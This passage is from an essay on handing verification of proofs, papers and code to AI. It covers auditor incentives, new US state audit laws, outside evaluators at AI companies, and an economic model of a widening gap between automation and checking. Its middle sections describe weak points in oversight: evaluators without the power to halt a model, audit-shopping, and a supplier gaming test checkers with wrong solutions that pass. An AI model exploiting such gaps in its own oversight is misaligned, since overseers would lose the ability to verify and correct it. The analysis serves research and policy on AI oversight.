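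It also asks mathematicians not to give AI systems credit for results. OpenAI, which had taken responsibility for the correctness of its ten mathematical results, rejected this request. According to MINT Research, the company argued that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated entirely.

The disagreement over credit matters less for checking than what it means to take responsibility for a proof. OpenAI can correct the record, as it did when it withdrew three manuscripts in October, and so can a mathematician who publishes an AI's proof. But if neither the company's staff nor the mathematician can follow the argument, a reader who doubts a step has nobody to ask. The declaration suggests remedies such as requiring a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, and outside review before submission.

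One of the declaration's stated values is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. Rejecting proofs based on the output of a company's private model would be hard for a journal to reconcile with that value, even if the model were usually right, because the author couldn't examine how the model had reached its conclusion.

### Independent verification organisations

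If a company is responsible for a machine's verdicts, outsiders need a way to find out whether the machine works. Governments often lack the expertise to do this themselves. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments should set the goals of AI regulation and license private regulators to pursue them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and competition would encourage the regulators to develop better methods.

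The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a voluntary scheme for auditing AI developers. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes the plan and criticises it. The government would set standards for outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to certify that developers meet them. Developers that opted in would get some protection from liability. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the plan would keep factual questions about safety separate from political decisions.

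Scholl's objection is about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an employee at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified these agencies too. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for leniency came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

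A bad reputation can destroy an auditor. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because there are so few of them. He also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the cost of a bad audit.

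Supporters of verification organisations can answer that licensing prevents this, because an organisation whose clients fail to meet the government's standards can lose its licence and, with it, all its income. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the government is to notice. Suppose an auditor has ten clients who pay the same fee, and one of them deserves a bad report but will leave if it gets one. Giving that report would cost the auditor a tenth of its income. An auditor that thinks only about money will be lenient unless leniency adds at least ten percentage points to its chance of losing the licence. For a risk that may not materialise for a decade, the added chance could be much smaller.

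The government could assign auditors at random, so that clients couldn't shop around. Scholl thinks this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the auditors' methods. That seems too pessimistic, because auditors could compete for something other than clients. For example, a public body could pay them more for finding serious problems that others had missed, though it would then have to guard against exaggerated reports.

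The same problem would arise if authors could choose which AI reviewer certified their papers. They could also shop around much more easily than the banks did, trying every approved system in an afternoon and submitting only the favourable result. A faulty paper would then get as many chances to pass as there were approved systems.

### What governments and companies have set up

The laws and pledges of 2026 all concern audits of companies that develop AI, carried out by people.

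*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Illinois's governor signed on 6 July as the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish it with limited redactions.

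The audit mainly tests whether a developer follows its own safety standards, so a company with weak standards could pass (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

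SB 813, which California passed in September, directs a state agency to designate independent verification organisations. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is weaker than Fathom's original idea because it doesn't require any developer to use a verification organisation and offers no immunity from lawsuits. An earlier version might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final text, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. By 2028, the agency must develop procedures for suspending a verification organisation, for example over a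 conflict of interest or a misleading report.

Removing the liability shield should please critics like Scholl, because developers now gain less from a lenient certificate. The change also gives developers less reason to volunteer.

The other law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must register first. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years and state what they couldn't assess. They may not audit systems they helped build. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

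The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own.

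### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

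METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the narrowest access, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

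*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before Anthropic announced these terms, that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. The right to publish answers part of the essay's criticism, but not the point about authority. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank can't remove them.

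### Would these rules cover an audit done by AI?

None of these measures specifically addresses audits by AI. California's register defines an auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation", so an AI system couldn't register as one. But a registered company could apparently have an AI do most of the work and then sign the result. In Illinois, the report must list the personnel involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, but the audit provisions don't specify how much of the checking those people must do themselves.

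Parts of the California laws would still be useful here. An auditor must tell the state its basis for any claim that its procedures are accurate or reliable. If it relies on an AI, that could mean disclosing how it tested the AI. When verification organisations apply, they must list the technologies and methods they propose to use.

The ban on auditing one's own work has a gap, though. It covers systems that the auditor designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. An auditor who used Claude to assess Anthropic's safety controls would probably not break it, even though Claude might share the blind spots of the systems Anthropic uses for the same purpose. An equivalent rule for machines would have to depend on which model the auditor's tools are built on, and preferably also on how often those tools make the same mistakes as the system under audit.

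### Auditing a machine auditor

Suppose a group of journals lets an AI reviewer reject or approve papers without a referee, and hires an outside body to audit the AI.

The auditor needs access to the system the journals actually use. A test of the supplier's demonstration version could be misleading, because its prompt or effort setting may differ. The auditor also needs the submitted papers, including the rejected ones. Illinois's law is a reasonable model. It gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need but lets a developer require them to read sensitive material on its premises.

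The journals would have to log every verdict. The log should record which version of the AI was used, which files and sources it read, what problems it reported, how many times the author had submitted the paper before, and whether an editor overruled the verdict. A rejected author could use this record in an appeal. If someone later discovers that one version missed a certain kind of error, the journals could also find every paper that version approved. The supplier should keep old versions of the model too, since the log can't show how they would have responded to a slightly different paper.

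To measure how many errors the AI misses, the auditor needs test papers that neither the supplier nor the authors have seen. Keeping them secret is difficult when the AI runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier receives each paper as soon as the test begins. The auditor could run the AI on its own machines, or disguise the test papers as ordinary submissions by sending them through the journals under invented names. It should replace the papers after using them. Suppliers also have a reason to buy access to tests. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a set of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that checks solutions, and MINT Research reports that only OpenAI has bought access to those programs. A company with such access could search for wrong solutions that a program accepts.

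Such tests cost far more than the reviews they check. Showing that an AI misses fewer than 1% of one kind of error takes about 300 papers. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends two hours on each paper, the test costs $60,000. The AI reviews of all 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 cost less than $23,000. A single conference is unlikely to pay for such a test, but conferences and journals that use the same AI could share the cost.

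Auditors' pay should also not depend on the supplier choosing them. The rules in Illinois and California against tying a fee to the result help, but a supplier can pay the full fee for an unfavorable report and hire someone else next year. A charge on every journal that uses AI reviewers could instead fund a common body, which would assign the auditors and set their fees. Journals have a reason to want strict audits that the supplier lacks, since they publish the papers that turn out to be wrong. But they also want cheap reviews, so the body would need some independence from them too.

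Finally, somebody has to be able to suspend the AI. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic but has no power to stop anything. In a June essay, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei himself called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The journals could agree in advance to stop counting an AI reviewer's approvals if an audit finds a false acceptance rate above a fixed limit, or if the supplier changes the model without telling them.

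The threat is only credible if someone else can do the checking in the meantime. A journal that has dismissed its referees would have to choose between publishing nothing and continuing to use a reviewer that has failed its audit. It could avoid this choice by keeping a smaller group of referees in regular practice, who could review the most urgent papers while the supplier fixes the fault.

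## How soon could checking be handed to machines?

People can stop repeating machines' checks before machines become better checkers than experts. Some software teams already merge changes that no person has read, although nobody has shown that AI reviewers are better than good programmers. According to MIT Sloan, people try to review AI-generated code line by line, but AI systems produce more than anyone can audit, and the code often ships anyway.

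AI could also become capable of checking work before people let it do so. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Peer Review in Transition* (2025), Helen King predicts that AI will become better than people at most aspects of peer review, but that each research community will decide for itself whether to use it. She expects some to prohibit it, so fields could hand over checking decades apart.

### A model of the gap between doing and checking

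Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic model of why checking falls behind. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simpler version of their model, the costs of automating and verifying task $i$ are

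$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \cdot t(i)}{S}$$

Here $K$ is computing power combined with the knowledge AI can draw on, $w$ is the wage, $t(i)$ is how long it takes to find out whether the task went right, and $S$ is the checkers' experience. The wait can be milliseconds for an error a compiler catches, or years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because whoever approved the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known.

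A company automates a task if $c_A$ is below the wage. It can afford to have a person check the result if $c_H$ is below its budget for checking, $B$. With $m_A$ for the share of tasks worth automating and $m_H$ for the share that people can afford to check, the "measurability gap" is

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The wage and the budget are both 1, and $t(i) = 10i$, so the tasks that are hardest to automate also take longest to show whether they went right.

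| | At first | Three times the computing power | Checkers also lose experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, $K$ | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Experience, $S$ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tasks worth automating | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks people can afford to check | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Measurability gap (percentage points) | −10 | 50 | 60 |
| Tasks automated without an affordable check | 0% | 50% | 60% |

Experience falls in the last column because people learn to check by doing routine work, which the machines have taken over. In the model, experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$, where $T_m$ is the share of time people spend on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is the share they spend practising in simulations, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. If $d$ is 0.1 and nobody uses simulations, cutting routine work from 40% to 30% of people's time lowers experience from 4 to 3. Spending the freed 10%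 on simulated practice would keep it at 4.

Companies may automate the unchecked tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues write the amount of work that goes wrong unnoticed as

$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work machines do, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can afford to check, and $\tau$ measures how closely the machines' work matches what people wanted. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and $\tau$ is 0.9. In the middle column, machines do 900 tasks, 500 of them unchecked, and 50 of those go wrong unnoticed. In the last column, 60 do. The model also makes $\tau$ fall as the gap widens, since nobody corrects the machines where nobody checks them.

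If this continues, the result is what Catalini and colleagues call a "hollow economy", in which measured output keeps rising while more and more of it fails to do what people wanted. One of their examples is a program that passes all its tests but contains a vulnerability that nobody notices until something triggers it.

The model can't predict either date, because it takes the growth of computing power as given. It shows only that the gap widens if machines improve faster than people's capacity to check.

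### Does checking have to stay human?

The model holds only while human time limits how much work can be checked. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". But a program can check a formal proof in seconds, no matter how long a human referee would need.

Catalini and colleagues allow for this in how they define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program only has to pass a test, they count it as execution instead, so the verification that remains is human by definition. A forecast depends on how much remains, and their own model implies that the amount shrinks. Experts who correct AI's work produce the examples that developers need to automate the same corrections, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse".

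They also consider using AI to verify AI. The cost of a check then becomes

$$c_H^*(i) = \min\left(\frac{w \cdot t(i)}{S},\ \frac{\xi}{K}\right)$$

where $\xi$ is the amount of computation a check requires. As computing power grows, the second term approaches zero, so every task becomes cheap to check and the gap disappears on paper. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. They represent this by multiplying the rate at which $\tau$ falls by a penalty "much greater than 1".

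They assume the size of that penalty instead of estimating it, though it should depend on how much the two systems' errors overlap. The formula also leaves out the wait for results when AI does the checking. An AI can read a drug application in a minute, but someone is still responsible for the approval until patients' results come in.

For human checks, by contrast, the model counts work as verified if people have the resources to check it, and has no term for the errors they miss. In the middle column, machines do 900 tasks and get 10% wrong. People check 400 of the tasks and catch 60% of the errors in them, so they miss 16 there and all 50 in the other 500 tasks, for a total of 66. A machine that catches only 40% of errors would let fewer through, 54, if it checked all 900 tasks.

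This is a legitimate reason for the second date to come first, though it doesn't justify dismissing the human checkers. If people keep checking their 400 tasks and the machine checks the other 500, only 46 errors get through. (The example ignores false alarms, and the machine could do worse on the tasks that people can't afford to check.)

### The case for an early date

AI has improved very quickly at some parts of checking, such as rerunning a published analysis to see whether the same numbers come out. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In September 2024, the best system, built on GPT-4o, scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%. Reproducing a number doesn't show that the analysis was the right one, but referees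 rarely have time even to rerun the analysis.

AI checks are also cheap enough to repeat. A journal could check every revision of every paper, and recheck its old papers whenever a better model came out. Developers can train checkers wherever they have ground truth, and that supply is growing because every confirmed bug or corrected proof can become a training example.

The amount of work to check may push people to hand checking to machines before these questions are settled. Anthropic reports that GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

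Suppose an engineer used to spend 10% to 15% of her hours on review, the range Monperrus gives for large organisations. If she stopped doing everything else, she could review about seven to ten times as much code at the same pace. An eightfold increase would take nearly all her time. To handle a further doubling, she would have to read faster, read less, or let AI do some of the reading.

Isaac Kohane, in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, notes that only a few journals use AI in reviewing so far, but predicts that its use will accelerate rapidly and produce higher-quality reviews.

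### The case for a late date

One obstacle is that some outcomes take years to appear. As Anthropic points out, greater intelligence is not enough to learn what a drug does over decades of use. If an AI checker judged drugs today and researchers compared its verdicts with ten years of patients' results, they wouldn't know how accurate it was until 2036, long after its developer had replaced it. They could test a new model on old drugs, but its training data might include the outcomes.

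Knowledge that specialists seldom write down is another obstacle. In a small subfield, a few dozen people may know which instrument gives unreliable readings or which result nobody has managed to repeat. Their confidential reviews may be the only record of this, so developers have little to train AI on. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that tasks strongly resist automation when success depends on context and has no objective measure. A researcher who tried AI review reached a similar view in *Scientific publication*. The AI caught many details but couldn't replace people in judging what was important or what would advance the field, though the researcher expects it to improve fast.

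A test at Anthropic suggests that AI's judgement is improving but still has far to go. The company collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed AI models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a better step than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. (Another Claude model judged the proposals.)

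AI reviewers often miss omissions. Developers may overcome this obstacle first, at least for the kinds of omission that someone anticipates, because they can create as many training examples as they like by deleting passages from complete papers.

A field may refuse to hand checking over to AI even where AI does it better. Editors of journals in political science, sociology and communication argue in *Peer Review 2027* that peer review is "irreplaceably human", and that people should become more involved in it as AI takes over other parts of research. Their argument isn't only about accuracy, so better test scores wouldn't answer it.

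Some arguments for a late date rest on old results. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, states that current AI finds only 21% of errors in manuscripts. That appears to be OpenAI's o3's score from May 2025. Later models have scored far higher, though the errors they were tested on were probably easier to find.

### Forecasts

Few forecasts are directly about checking. The closest is a prediction market, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, based on a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It compares AI with the median reviewer at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, separately on whose reviews people prefer and on which is better at spotting important errors. Traders have put the probability at 73%, but the result depends on Ngo's opinion, so even a "yes" wouldn't be a measurement of how well AI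 reviews papers.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question related to the second date, about AI deciding whether the events predicted on the site have happened. The forecast was 70% for 2030 and 91% for 2035, as listed beside Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*. Only 62 people had contributed, and deciding whether an event happened is usually much easier than deciding whether a paper is right.

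Most related forecasting questions are about AI producing work rather than checking it. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* expected one to appear in a top-50 scientific journal in November 2027, but there were only 23 of them, and their forecasts ranged from August 2026 to May 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* gave a 63% chance that one of three leading machine-learning conferences would publish such a paper before 2028. These papers would add to the work that needs checking, but they wouldn't show whether AI or human experts check it better.

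AI companies' forecasts are indirect evidence too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark sees at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its successor with no human involvement. No person would then be repeating the checks, so Clark is in effect forecasting that AI research could reach the second date, but not that the machines will check better than people.

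Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and review the AI's instead. If human reviewers can't keep up with the AI, review will limit how fast AI develops. AI companies like Anthropic know their own systems well, but they also sell them, and their targets don't show how likely they are to meet them.

### What would change a forecast?

The most useful evidence about the first date would come from giving experts and current AI reviewers the same work, such as the Django patches or the psychology papers, with enough time for the experts to do their best. If the experts found far fewer errors of every type than the AI, including omissions, machines would already be better at checking that kind of work. If the experts easily found errors that every AI system missed, the date would be later, at least for those errors.

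To measure how fast models improve at checking, testers could run successive models on Son and colleagues' set of acknowledged errors, adding errors discovered after each model's training ended. They should also track how many errors the best models all miss. If each model improves but that number hardly changes, using several models together will add little safety.

For the second date, companies could publish the share of merged changes that no person had read and how often those changes later caused failures. If the share rose and the failure rate didn't, other companies would probably follow. A disaster traced to a change that only an AI had approved could discourage them.

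They could also measure how often an independent panel sides with the human checker when she disagrees with the machine. If the panel rarely does, even when she has information the machine lacks, there is little reason to keep paying her to repeat the check.

Insurance prices would be another sign. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by insuring their systems' results. An insurer that charged the same premium whether or not a person had repeated the check would be betting its own money that the person made no difference.
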